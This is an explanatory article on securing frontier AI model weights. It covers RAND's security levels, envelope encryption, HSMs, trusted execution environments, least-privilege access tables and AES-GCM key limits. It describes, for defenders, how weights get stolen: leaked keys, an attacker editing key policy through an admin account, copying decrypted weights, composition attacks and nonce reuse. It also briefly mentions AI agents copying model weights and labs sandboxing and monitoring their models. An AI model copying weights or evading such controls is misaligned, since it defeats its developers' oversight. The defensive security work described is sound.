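# Controlling access to AI model weights with scoped credentials, derived keys and tamper-resistant hardware

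## What is being protected and the tools used to protect it

A large AI model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The program sets out the order of the calculations, known as the architecture, and training sets the values of the weights. Anyone who has both the program and the weights can run and alter the model. Controlling access to the weights means deciding who may run, read or copy them, and enforcing that decision with encryption, credentials that limit what each party can do, and tamper-resistant hardware. The problem arises because staff, servers, a cloud provider, a customer and an outside evaluator may all need the same model.

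### Weights, and why a copy is permanent

Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte. A checkpoint, or saved version of the model, takes up one terabyte (1 TB). The developer splits it into 1,024 files, called shards, of just under a gigabyte each.

A model's weights are the most convenient thing to steal from an AI developer. RAND, an American research organisation, explains why in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Rebuilding a model from scratch takes the computing power, data and research that went into it, and reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer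 from the structure of the weights.

Someone who steals a model's weights file leaves the original in place and gets a copy that works without contacting the developer. The developer can cancel accounts, change keys and go to court, but none of these steps erases a copy it cannot find. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

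A customer who uses a model through an online service sends and receives text, and the developer can log each request, refuse it, cap the number of requests or close the account. Someone who holds the weights faces none of these limits and can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. The service still leaks some information about the model. RAND's list of attacks includes model extraction (working out the weights from the model's answers) and distillation (training a second model on those answers). But both attacks depend on access that the developer can monitor and cut off.

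The large size of model weights also helps the defender. Copying out a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and somebody may notice in that time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with research ideas, which can leak in a short conversation.

### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. If a piece of a weight is 1011 and the key is 0110, encryption flips each bit of the weight where the key has a 1, which gives 1101. Flipping the same bits again restores 1011. AES-GCM, a standard cipher, uses a short key, commonly 256 bits, to generate a stream of bits as long as the file, then uses that stream to flip the file's bits in the same way. It is fast enough to encrypt a terabyte of weights. However, the weights' size no longer makes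 them harder to steal if the key can be stolen too, since the key to all 1,024 shards can be 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper.

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys, one that anyone may know and one that its owner keeps private. In a toy version of the RSA cipher, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 31. The owner raises 31 to the power 7 and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 4. Anyone can factor 33 and work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers of six hundred digits or more, which nobody knows how to factor. Public-key operations are too slow for encrypting a terabyte, so a developer would encrypt only the 32-byte symmetric key under a customer's public key and send that.

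A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. If one bit of a shard changes, its fingerprint changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A server that loads the checkpoint can find a damaged shard by comparing the fingerprints of the checkpoint's 1,024 shards with the developer's list. An attacker who can replace both the shard and the list will pass this check, because anyone can compute a hash.

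A message authentication code fixes this by mixing a secret key, shared by the developer and the server, into the fingerprint. An attacker without the key can swap the shard but cannot compute the matching code. AES-GCM attaches such a code to everything it encrypts. Either holder of the key could have produced the code, so it cannot prove to an outsider which of them did.

Outsiders can verify a digital signature because the signer uses a private key and everyone else checks the result with the matching public key. With the toy numbers above, suppose the fingerprint of a shard is 5. The developer raises 5 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 14 to the power 3 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5, but only the holder of the private key could have found 14.

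### Services and hardware that guard keys

A key service holds keys on behalf of other systems and checks each request against a policy. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that decryption then depends on being authorised under the service's policy rather than on knowing the key. The usual arrangement is envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weight shards and a wrapping key, which stays inside the service, encrypts the data key. An inference server (a machine that runs the model for users) sends the encrypted data key to the service. If the policy lists that server, the service decrypts the key, returns it and records the event.

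A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and has no command for exporting them in readable form. If a key service keeps its wrapping key, which encrypts the data keys, in an HSM, a thief who steals the service's disks can't decrypt the data keys on them. However, a thief who logs in as an administrator can use the HSM to unwrap a data key.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a processor or accelerator that protects data while a program is using it. The hardware shields the TEE's memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. An employee of the cloud provider could otherwise get the weights by dumping the memory of a server running the developer's model. With a TEE, the hardware blocks the read or returns only ciphertext.

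That employee could still start an ordinary program and claim that it was running in a TEE. Attestation checks such claims. The hardware hashes the code and settings it loads, then signs this hash, called the measurement, with a private key that the manufacturer vouches for. If the developer expects a measurement beginning 9f3c but receives one beginning 41b0, it knows that the code or settings are different, and its key service can withhold the key. A valid attestation identifies the code but cannot show that it is free of bugs.

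### Why the weights must be readable somewhere

To answer a prompt, a chip converts it into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights, layer after layer. Multiplying by weights encrypted in the ordinary way would produce noise, so some memory must hold the decrypted weights while the model runs.

Homomorphic encryption is the known exception. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that the key holder can decrypt. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, and concluded that full decryption was unavoidable. It has become faster since. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running a model of 8 billion weights on a 128-token prompt in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100 accelerator. *TurboFHE*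 (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a task of the same size to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one H100 needs well under a second. These times are for reading the prompt and exclude generating the answer. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, which is a crude assumption, the trillion-weight model would need over three hours on one H100 to read the same prompt.

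A more serious objection than speed is arguably that these systems encrypt the user's prompt but not the weights. Fan and colleagues state that their server holds the weights in plaintext and that they do not try to protect them. *Fiona* (2026), another attempt to speed up homomorphic inference, starts from the same arrangement. Encrypting the weights is possible in principle, and *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists it as one of two common set-ups. If the prompt is to stay secret too, the computer must multiply ciphertext by ciphertext, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) identifies as especially computationally demanding. In an ordinary homomorphic scheme, the answer is also encrypted under the same key as the weights, so a customer who could decrypt the answers could also decrypt the model.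 The developer would have to decrypt every answer itself.

Secure multi-party computation splits a calculation among several computers so that none sees all the inputs. Some of these systems hide the model as well as the prompt, and Fan and colleagues cite one that handled a model with 7 billion weights. However, the computers must exchange messages throughout the calculation, and the protection generally depends on the parties not colluding.

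For a model of frontier size, encryption protects the weights on disk and on the network, but ends at the chip that does the arithmetic. Security then depends mainly on protecting two smaller targets, the keys and the point of decryption. The ciphertext still needs some protection, because a thief can store it for years and wait for a key to leak or for someone to break the cipher.

### RAND's five security levels

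How well a developer must guard those two places depends on the attacker. RAND identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampering with suppliers and military takeover. Few involve breaking a cipher. RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions of the attacker classes. The last column of the table below lists selected measures from RAND's benchmarks that bear on weights and keys.

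| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Approximate size of the operation | Measures for weights and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | All keys in a key management system; encrypted transport |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff reach weights only through software that makes copying harder |
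| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | TEEs where available; hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; no back-up route for recovering keys |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The definitions stop short of a guarantee. An SL4 system can "likely" thwart most standard operations by its class of attacker, and for SL5 RAND asks only that the claim be plausible. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, even the best key service cannot protect a forgotten unencrypted copy. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others that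 no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

In mid-2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and it is still a target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March 2026, is meant to make the level attainable by 2028 or 2029. The draft identifies a gap where decryption happens, because memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on a TEE in the host processor, and the makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites for running trained models at SL5, though these would have limited connectivity and fixed software.

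### Three ways the protection fails

An attacker can get around the encryption on model weights in three ways without breaking the cipher, and a defence against one may offer no protection against the others.

**A key is stolen.** The attacker obtains the 32-byte data key, perhaps from a log file or a careless backup, along with a copy of the encrypted shards, and decrypts them on their own machine. The key service receives no request, so it records nothing. If the developer later re-encrypts its checkpoint under a new key, the old key still decrypts the attacker's copy.

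**A key is used without permission.** The wrapping key never leaves its HSM in this case. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the administrator account of a developer on Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them and edits the policy to give himself permission to decrypt. The service then decrypts for him because the policy allows it. This misuse should leave a trace in the logs, and the developer can stop it by correcting the policy. But with envelope encryption, a single unauthorized request may return the data key, and the attacker then has a stolen key as well.

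**An attacker copies decrypted weights.** The attacker needs no key because an authorised machine has already decrypted them. For example, an employee might copy the files from a research server, or a bug in the program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) might leak them over its network connection. The key service's logs look normal because they show a legitimate request from a legitimate machine. Evidence of the theft has to come from elsewhere, such as an unexplained terabyte of outgoing traffic.

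## Deciding who needs which access, and against which attackers

Before encrypting anything, a developer has to work out what each party needs to do with the weights. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving each party only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. An engineer who restarts crashed servers, for example, doesn't need permission to open the files on them.

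The developer can record these decisions in an access table, with a row for each party and a column for each operation. Suppose the developer of the trillion-weight model has five parties to provide for:

- its inference fleet, the servers that answer users' requests
- its interpretability researchers, who study how the model works internally
- the cloud provider that rents it machines
- a customer, say a bank, that wants to run the model in its own data centre
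- an outside evaluator, who has 30 days to test the model for dangerous abilities

### Five operations

Running the model means sending it prompts and receiving text, which gives away the least.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer. Someone who can read all of them can work out the weights. For example, if a layer multiplies two numbers by a 2 × 2 matrix, and turns (1, 0) into (3, 5) and (0, 1) into (2, 7), the columns of the matrix must be (3, 5) and (2, 7). Real activations are messier, but any two independent inputs and their outputs are enough to solve for the four weights. For a layer 10,000 numbers wide, 10,000 such pairs are enough, apart from rounding errors. Anyone with an unrestricted right to read activations can therefore copy the weights, but slowly, because they have to extract at least as many numbers as the matrix contains.

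Output probabilities, the model's scores for each possible next token, reveal less. A model might compute scores for 100,000 tokens by mixing 10,000 fixed columns of weights in varying proportions. With slightly more than 10,000 complete lists of scores, an outsider can work out the width of the last layer and recover its matrix up to a change of coordinates. The same calculation does not recover the earlier layers. A developer can make this attack harder by returning only the few highest scores.

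Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. It produces a second set of weights that needs as much protection as the first, and arguably more if the training has removed the model's refusals.

Copying files can mean copying encrypted shards or readable ones, so the table has to specify which. Changing policy means editing the key service's rules for releasing keys. Anyone who can do that can grant themselves the other four operations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic described an attack of this kind through an Amazon administrator account.

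| Party | Run the model | Read activations or output probabilities | Fine-tune | Copy files | Change policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference fleet | Yes | No | No | Encrypted only | No |
| Interpretability researchers | Yes | Yes, on the developer's servers | No | No | No |
| Cloud provider | No | No | No | Encrypted only | No |
| Customer with its own data centre | Yes, on approved machines | No | No | Encrypted only | No |
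| Outside evaluator | Yes, for 30 days | Output probabilities, for 30 days | Yes, on the developer's servers, for 30 days | No | No |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The inference servers have to compute activations and probabilities, but nobody needs the servers to record or send them out. The evaluator is allowed to fine-tune because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, and further training is one way to find out. None of the five parties is allowed to change policy. A few of the developer's security staff have that permission, and none of them should be able to use it alone.

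A "yes" in the table is too vague for a machine to enforce, so the developer has to give each grant a scope that states which weights it covers, who may use them, for which operations, where and until when. The evaluator's scope might let four named testers submit prompts and fine-tuning jobs to one checkpoint, on one group of test servers, until midnight on day 30. If the developer forgot to name the checkpoint, the evaluator could also query next month's unreleased model.

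AI agents, models that act on a computer by themselves, need their own rows in the access table. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that three US agencies, in guidance published in October 2026, called for least-privilege access for agents and flagged the copying of model weights as a particular concern.

### Who needs readable weights

Two of the five parties never need readable weights. The cloud provider stores the shards, backs them up and replaces broken disks, all of which it can do with ciphertext. The evaluator sends prompts and training examples to the developer's servers and gets back text, scores and query access to the fine-tuned model.

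The machines in the inference fleet need access to the model weights, but the engineers who maintain those machines can do most of their work without it.

The same distinction helps in deciding what access the researchers need. Thiergart and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal calculations, requires direct access to weights, as do training, inference and fine-tuning. Their draft SL5 standard puts all four inside "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. The researcher's program runs in the enclave and sends out results, while the researcher stays outside. The draft prohibits interactive coding in the enclave and requires testing and a digital signature for every program. This slows down researchers who are used to changing a line of code and running it again a minute later. They could reduce the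 delay by writing and debugging on a less sensitive model, which the draft allows outside the enclave.

The customer's row is the hardest to enforce. The table lists the customer's machines as needing the weights and its staff as not needing them, but the machines hold readable weights in a building where the staff can open the cabinets.

In practice, researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a May talk on protecting data centres and weights. A readable copy on a laptop bypasses every rule in the table. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists storage on secure servers instead of local devices among its basic controls, along with encryption and role-based access. When it released its first report on weight security, RAND (2024) urged developers to move all copies onto a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people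 authorised to access them. It added that no developer had widely implemented these measures, though all were feasible within a year.

### How the attacker changes the design

The access table describes what honest parties need, but the cost of enforcing it depends on who might attack. For example, RAND estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 percent chance.

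The controls needed for the cloud provider's row depend on which attackers the developer fears. If it fears only outside criminals, it can let the provider encrypt the shards and keep the keys, since both companies want to keep the same criminals out. If it also fears a bribed employee of the provider, it has to control the keys itself and release them only to trusted execution environments. The provider's permissions are the same in both cases, but they are much harder to enforce in the second. With today's accelerators, even controlling the keys this way may not stop a state that can send its own technicians into the building. Against such a state, the developer needs a building it controls and guards, and may have to do without the provider altogether.

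RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) is a plan for the middle case, in which the attackers are organised criminals and insiders. It sets out 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and designed them so that an organisation could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

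At this level, researchers' access probably deserves the most attention. An outside criminal has to break in first, while a researcher already has a login, knows where the weights are and has a good reason to run unusual programs on them. The developer therefore has to check what leaves the servers as well as who logs in to them.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues uses the same NIST catalogue but assumes a far stronger attacker. It contains 43 controls, many fewer than the SL3 framework, because this first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and new chips. A developer would need most of the ordinary high-security controls as well.

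To protect keys, the draft requires each AI accelerator in an enclave to have a dedicated secure component that the host computer cannot read. The accelerator receives encrypted weights, decrypts them internally, and encrypts its data again before the host can access it. An administrator who takes over the host would see only ciphertext.

The draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the protected models or on the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one must be a custodian, someone at the highest of five levels of vetting. According to the draft, the second person is needed because private companies can't vet their staff well enough to catch someone recruited by a sophisticated adversary. It lists as an open question whether any private company can vet staff that well without government help.

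The draft requires accelerators that prove their identity and firmware to remote parties, run only signed code, and resist tampering wherever weights exist in readable form. Today's commercial chips do not meet these requirements, and the draft directs developers to negotiate with chip makers while a chip is still being designed.

The draft also describes a "composition attack", which an access table can't prevent because the attacker combines operations that are each permitted. One approved program might move a block of weights into a work area, and another might export whatever is in the work area as a result. Each program passes review on its own, but together they leak the model. The draft reports that current systems have no mechanism to prevent this. It suggests using firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order, or larger blocks of code that someone has checked as a whole.

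The draft's last line of defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It does not specify a rate, but the example model can illustrate the effect of one. If the developer wants the theft of 1 TB to take a year, it can let out at most about 32 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, that is 8,000 tokens per second, enough to answer some 260 people at once if each receives 30 tokens per second. This might be enough for a research staff, but a popular public service would need many times more.

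The limit would restrict interpretability research more. If the model has 100 layers, each with 10,000 activations of two bytes, a single token produces 2 megabytes of activations, which would take about a minute to leave the enclave. The draft acknowledges that its limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need. It proposes moving the systems that use the data into the enclave when people need more, and letting out only summaries. Under this arrangement, researchers would still have permission to read activations but could not take them out of the enclave.

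The evaluator and the customer lose more. The draft prohibits any connection between the SL5 network and the outside world, so the evaluator would have to work inside a compliant facility, escorted by a custodian. The bank's data centre would have to meet every SL5 requirement, or the bank would have to give up running the model there. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could continue inference at SL5 at all. The draft's main use case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose model would by then be worth more used internally than sold to customers.

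RAND's proposed high-security data centres, by contrast, would run only inference. Their systems would be divided into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND recommends these data centres for national security and emergency response, and says that developers could build them with existing technology. Fixed software suits a model that answers the same kinds of request for months, but it would give little flexibility to the researchers or to an evaluator who wants to fine-tune.

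A developer can plan against different attackers for different models. Under the SL5 draft, each organisation decides which models pass the threshold for full protection. For example, a developer could keep its newest checkpoint under SL5 rules, with two or three rows in the table, and offer last year's model to all five parties under SL3.

### What developers say and what outsiders estimate

The following accounts of developers' practice are self-reported. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* includes a statement that is evidently from OpenAI, since it refers to "our technology partner Microsoft". According to the statement, outside parties get access to the most capable models through an online interface so that the weights remain controlled. This matches the evaluator's row above, which allows running the model but forbids copying it. In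 *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says that it also controls the models themselves, by containing them in sandboxes (restricted environments) during research and closely monitoring their behaviour when it deploys them internally.

Published plans may also aim lower than one would expect. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, writes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. This is Nevo's reading of the company's commitments, which it may since have revised.

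Estimates of the security that laboratories have achieved are weaker evidence still. In May 2025 Thiergart personally estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the story relied on two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes another personal estimate, from Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, that they are "not even fully" at SL3.

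These estimates roughly agree, although Thiergart and Rosen both argue for stronger security and no laboratory has published an audit that would confirm or refute them. If the estimates are right, a developer that encrypts its weights today should assume that a capable state could get past its other defences. Rosen told the Financial Times that stopping such an attacker would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access, and that these steps could slow the companies' work on new models.

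## Encrypting a checkpoint under a hierarchy of keys

If the developer encrypts the shards before they reach the cloud provider's disks and keeps control of the keys, the provider can store the shards but not read them. The encryption is routine. The developer's main decision is how many keys to use and which keys decrypt which others, because that structure determines how much a leaked key exposes and how much work it takes to replace one.

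### Keys that encrypt other keys

In envelope encryption, only the data key goes to the key service. If the weights went there too, every server that loaded the model would have to send a terabyte through the service. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives a limit of 64 KiB per request for Google's key service.

The developer could use three levels of keys: a data key for each shard, a version key for each version of the model, and one root key. To encrypt shard 17 of version 3:

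1. The machine that holds the readable checkpoint generates a random 32-byte data key.
2. It encrypts the shard with AES-GCM under this key.
3. It sends the data key to the key service, which wraps it (encrypts it) under the key for version 3 and returns the result.
4. The machine stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted shard and erases the readable data key.

It then repeats this for the other 1,023 shards, with a new data key for each. The key service wraps the version key under the root key, which stays in an HSM. For the most sensitive models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying the readable checkpoint once the encrypted one is in place, since a thief would otherwise target the readable copy.

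To load the shard, an inference server sends the wrapped data key to the service. If the policy allows the request, the service unwraps the version key with the root key, unwraps the data key with the version key, and returns only the data key, over an encrypted connection.

The service can wrap keys with the method from Schaad and Housley (2002), *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Key Wrap Algorithm*. It splits the 32-byte key into four blocks of 8 bytes, adds a fifth block with a fixed value, and mixes all five by running AES 24 times, which produces a 40-byte wrapped key. When the service unwraps the key, it checks that the fixed value has reappeared and returns an error if it hasn't. If the wrapped key is damaged or the service uses the wrong wrapping key, there is only a 1 in 2^64 chance that the fixed value will reappear anyway.

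Giving each version its own key means that a developer with 20 versions of its model has only 20 keys to rewrap when it changes the root key. Two levels would also work, with the root key wrapping every data key directly, but the developer would then have 20,480 keys to rewrap. Version keys also make scopes easier to enforce, because the service can let the outside evaluator's test servers use the key for version 3 and refuse them the key for version 4.

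*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a working file format with two levels of keys. It extends Safetensors, a common format for distributing weights, by giving each tensor (a matrix or other array of weights) its own random data key and wrapping all the data keys with a single master key. The file's header, which lists the name and shape of every tensor, stays readable so that existing software can find and load one tensor at a time. Anyone who can read the storage can therefore see much of the model's architecture. A developer that wants to keep the architecture secret would have to encrypt the header too, which would make loading less convenient.

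In their format, the loading program receives the master key itself after passing a policy check, so a server that leaks this key exposes every tensor in the file. The three-level design avoids this by keeping the version key in the service, but it needs more requests. Google's *I want to use client-side encryption with a cloud KMS* describes a software library, Tink, whose automatic envelope mode calls the key service for every encryption or decryption. At that rate, a thousand servers loading 1,024 shards each would make about a million calls. The developer could instead bundle the 1,024 data keys (32 KiB in total) and have the service decrypt them in one request, but a server that needed only a few shards would then get the keys to all of them.

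### Tying each file to its place

AES-GCM produces an authentication code, called a tag, that reveals altered shards but not necessarily moved ones. An attacker who can write to the storage could swap shards 17 and 18, along with their wrapped keys. Every key would unwrap correctly and every tag would match, but the server would load the weights in the wrong order. If two versions share a wrapping key, the attacker could also replace the current model with an older one that refuses fewer harmful requests. Schaad and Housley's method can't prevent this because its only inputs are the wrapping key and the key to be wrapped, with no label to identify the shard or version.

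The NIST standard for AES-GCM, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), allows for additional authenticated data, which is used to compute the authentication tag but isn't encrypted. The developer can use a label such as "model A, version 3, shard 17 of 1,024" as this data. A server that is about to load shard 17 supplies the label when it decrypts. If it has received shard 18 instead, the tag doesn't match, and AES-GCM returns an error and no weights.

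The error means that the ciphertext, label, tag or nonce (a number explained below) is wrong, but it does not identify which one, or whether the cause is an attack or a failing disk. The server should therefore stop loading and log the label it expected, so that staff can compare the shard with a backup.

The server also has to get the expected label from somewhere the attacker can't edit, such as a signed deployment file. If it reads the label from the shard's header, the attacker can move the label along with the shard. If the attacker can change the server's instructions from "load version 3" to "load version 2", every label will match and the older model will load without an error.

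Any machine that has the data key can also produce a valid tag. To detect forgeries by its own key holders, the developer should digitally sign the SHA-256 fingerprints of the encrypted shards. RAND lists digital signatures among its controls for checking weights. Zhu and colleagues instead sign the header, which contains the tags. This is enough against an outsider without keys, the attacker they assume. However, someone who has the data key can construct a different shard with the same tag, because the function that computes the tag is not a cryptographic hash.

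### How much one key can encrypt

AES encrypts one 16-byte block at a time. AES-GCM produces its stream of bits by encrypting a series of blocks, each consisting of a 12-byte nonce, which must never repeat under the same key, and a 4-byte counter. The counter can take about 4.3 billion values before it wraps around and the stream repeats. Dworkin therefore limits a single message to 2^39 − 256 bits, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. The 1 TB checkpoint would need at least 15 messages, but a 977 MB shard fits in one.

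But a server shouldn't use any part of a message until it has checked the tag for the whole message, and with one message per shard it would have to hold nearly a gigabyte in memory. The developer can instead split each shard into 1 MiB chunks, each with its own nonce and tag. This gives 932 chunks per shard and about 954,000 for the checkpoint, and the nonces and tags add about 27 MB. The label has to include the chunk's number and the total number of chunks, or an attacker could reorder the chunks or cut off the end of a shard.

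If the software picks nonces at random, Dworkin allows at most 2^32 encryptions (about 4.3 billion) under one key, which keeps the chance of a repeat below one in four billion. Encrypting the whole terabyte checkpoint under a single key takes about 954,000 encryptions, so the developer could do it about 4,500 times. A training run that saved a checkpoint every hour under the same key would reach the limit in about six months. Google Cloud recommends generating a new data key for every write. If the developer does this for each shard, each key is used for only 932 encryptions, far below the limit.

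A repeated nonce can expose the weights. Suppose two chunks begin with 1011 and 0010, and the same stream, 0110, encrypts both. The ciphertexts begin with 1101 and 0100. An attacker who compares them and writes a 1 wherever they differ gets 1001, which also shows where the original chunks differ. If one chunk came from a published model and the other from the developer's private fine-tuned version of it, the attacker can work out the private weights. According to Dworkin, a repeat is also likely to reveal the secret value used to compute the tags, and the attacker can then forge chunks that pass the check, usually with no way for the decrypting server to notice.

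The developer can avoid the 2^32 limit by numbering the nonces instead of choosing them at random. Dworkin exempts 12-byte nonces that consist of a fixed part and a counter. The shard number could serve as the fixed part and the chunk number as the counter. However, this is dangerous if the weights change. If an engineer retrains the model slightly and encrypts shard 17 again under the old data key, each chunk gets the same nonce it had before. Generating a new data key for every write also prevents this mistake.

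NIST is revising the standard. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reported that participants at two workshops had described the 2^32 limit as a significant problem because it can force busy systems to change keys often. The *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), published in June, proposed an additional, wider version of AES-GCM that might allow 2^64 encryptions per key. It also confirmed that the revision would drop tags shorter than 96 bits. NIST had not yet drafted the new standard, so the 2007 limits still applied. A developer that uses full 128-bit tags and a new key for every shard would have little to change.

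The total amount of data under a key matters too. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, a working draft, give an upper limit on an attacker's chance of telling AES-GCM ciphertext from random noise:

(s + q + 1)² / 2^129

Here s is the number of 16-byte blocks and q is the number of messages. One terabyte is 62.5 billion blocks, so encrypting the whole checkpoint once under one key gives odds of about 2^−57, or one in 170 quadrillion. This misses the target for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, which is less than 2^−60 per key. That is only a weak reason to use more than one key, because the odds are still tiny, an attacker who can tell ciphertext from noise is still far from reading the weights, and a leaked key is much more likely. The formula applies to a single key, and Günther and colleagues give others for systems with many keys.

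### The cost of replacing a key

To replace a version key, the key service unwraps the 1,024 data keys and wraps them again under a new version key. At 40 bytes each, the wrapped keys take up 40 KiB, and the encrypted shards stay as they are. Replacing a data key takes more work, because the developer has to decrypt the shard and encrypt it again.

| Key to replace | What the developer rewrites | Amount of data |
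|---|---|---|
| Root key | The wrapped version keys | 40 bytes per version |
| Version key | The 1,024 wrapped data keys | 40 KiB |
| One data key | One shard and its wrapped key | Just under 1 GB |
| All data keys of a version | Every shard and every wrapped key | 1 TB |

A real file format needs somewhat more room. Zhu and colleagues found that each encrypted tensor added about 0.25 KB to the header, because the header also stores nonces and tags and writes everything as text. For 1,024 keys, that would be about 256 KB. The developer would also have to sign the header again after rewrapping the keys, since the signature covers them.

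In their measurements on one server with an ordinary hard disk, loading and decrypting a model of about 65 GB took 95 seconds, and encrypting and saving it took 150 seconds. At that rate, re-encrypting 1 TB would take about an hour. Judging by their timings for a single tensor of about 300 MiB, the cipher would account for only five or six minutes of this. Copying data in memory and writing it to disk take up much of the rest.

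Re-encrypting the weights takes only an hour of one server's time. The bigger concerns are exposure and redistribution. A machine has to hold readable weights while it re-encrypts them, which gives an attacker another chance to copy them. Then every server, backup system and customer that stores the encrypted shards has to download a terabyte of new ones.

Rewrapping avoids the work of re-encryption but leaves the data keys unchanged, so someone who already has the data key for shard 17 can still decrypt that shard. Someone who has stolen the old version key can also unwrap the data keys if they copied the old wrapped keys earlier or can find them in a backup. Rewrapping is therefore enough only if the developer is confident that no data key has leaked and can delete every copy of the old wrapped keys. If a key has been exposed and the developer can't rule out that data keys leaked too, it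 needs to re-encrypt.

### One key per model, per stage or per file

A trillion-weight model is usually too large for one accelerator, so the developer must divide it among several. In pipeline parallelism, each machine runs a group of consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the next machine. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) describes a two-machine example in which each machine reads only the weights of its own stage. If the developer divides its model into eight equal stages, each machine needs 128 of the 1,024 shards. The developer could use one data key for the whole version, one for each stage or one for each shard.

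| One data key for each | Number of keys | What one leaked key exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 1 | 1 TB, the whole model |
| Pipeline stage | 8 | 125 GB, an eighth of the layers |
| Shard | 1,024 | Just under 1 GB, about 0.1 percent of the weights |

In each case, the thief also needs the matching ciphertext. Using one key per model is by far the worst choice, since a single careless log entry containing the key exposes all the weights. A thief who can decrypt only one stage can't run the model, although that stage's layers would reveal part of its design and might save some work in training a copy.

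The difference between stage keys and shard keys is smaller than it looks in the table, because keys often leak in groups. An attacker who breaks into a machine running stage 2 finds either 128 shard keys or one stage key in its memory, and can read the same 125 GB either way. The key service's policy should limit the damage by refusing that machine the keys to the other seven stages. Even this may not help much if all eight machines run the same software, because the same flaw will probably let the attacker into all of them.

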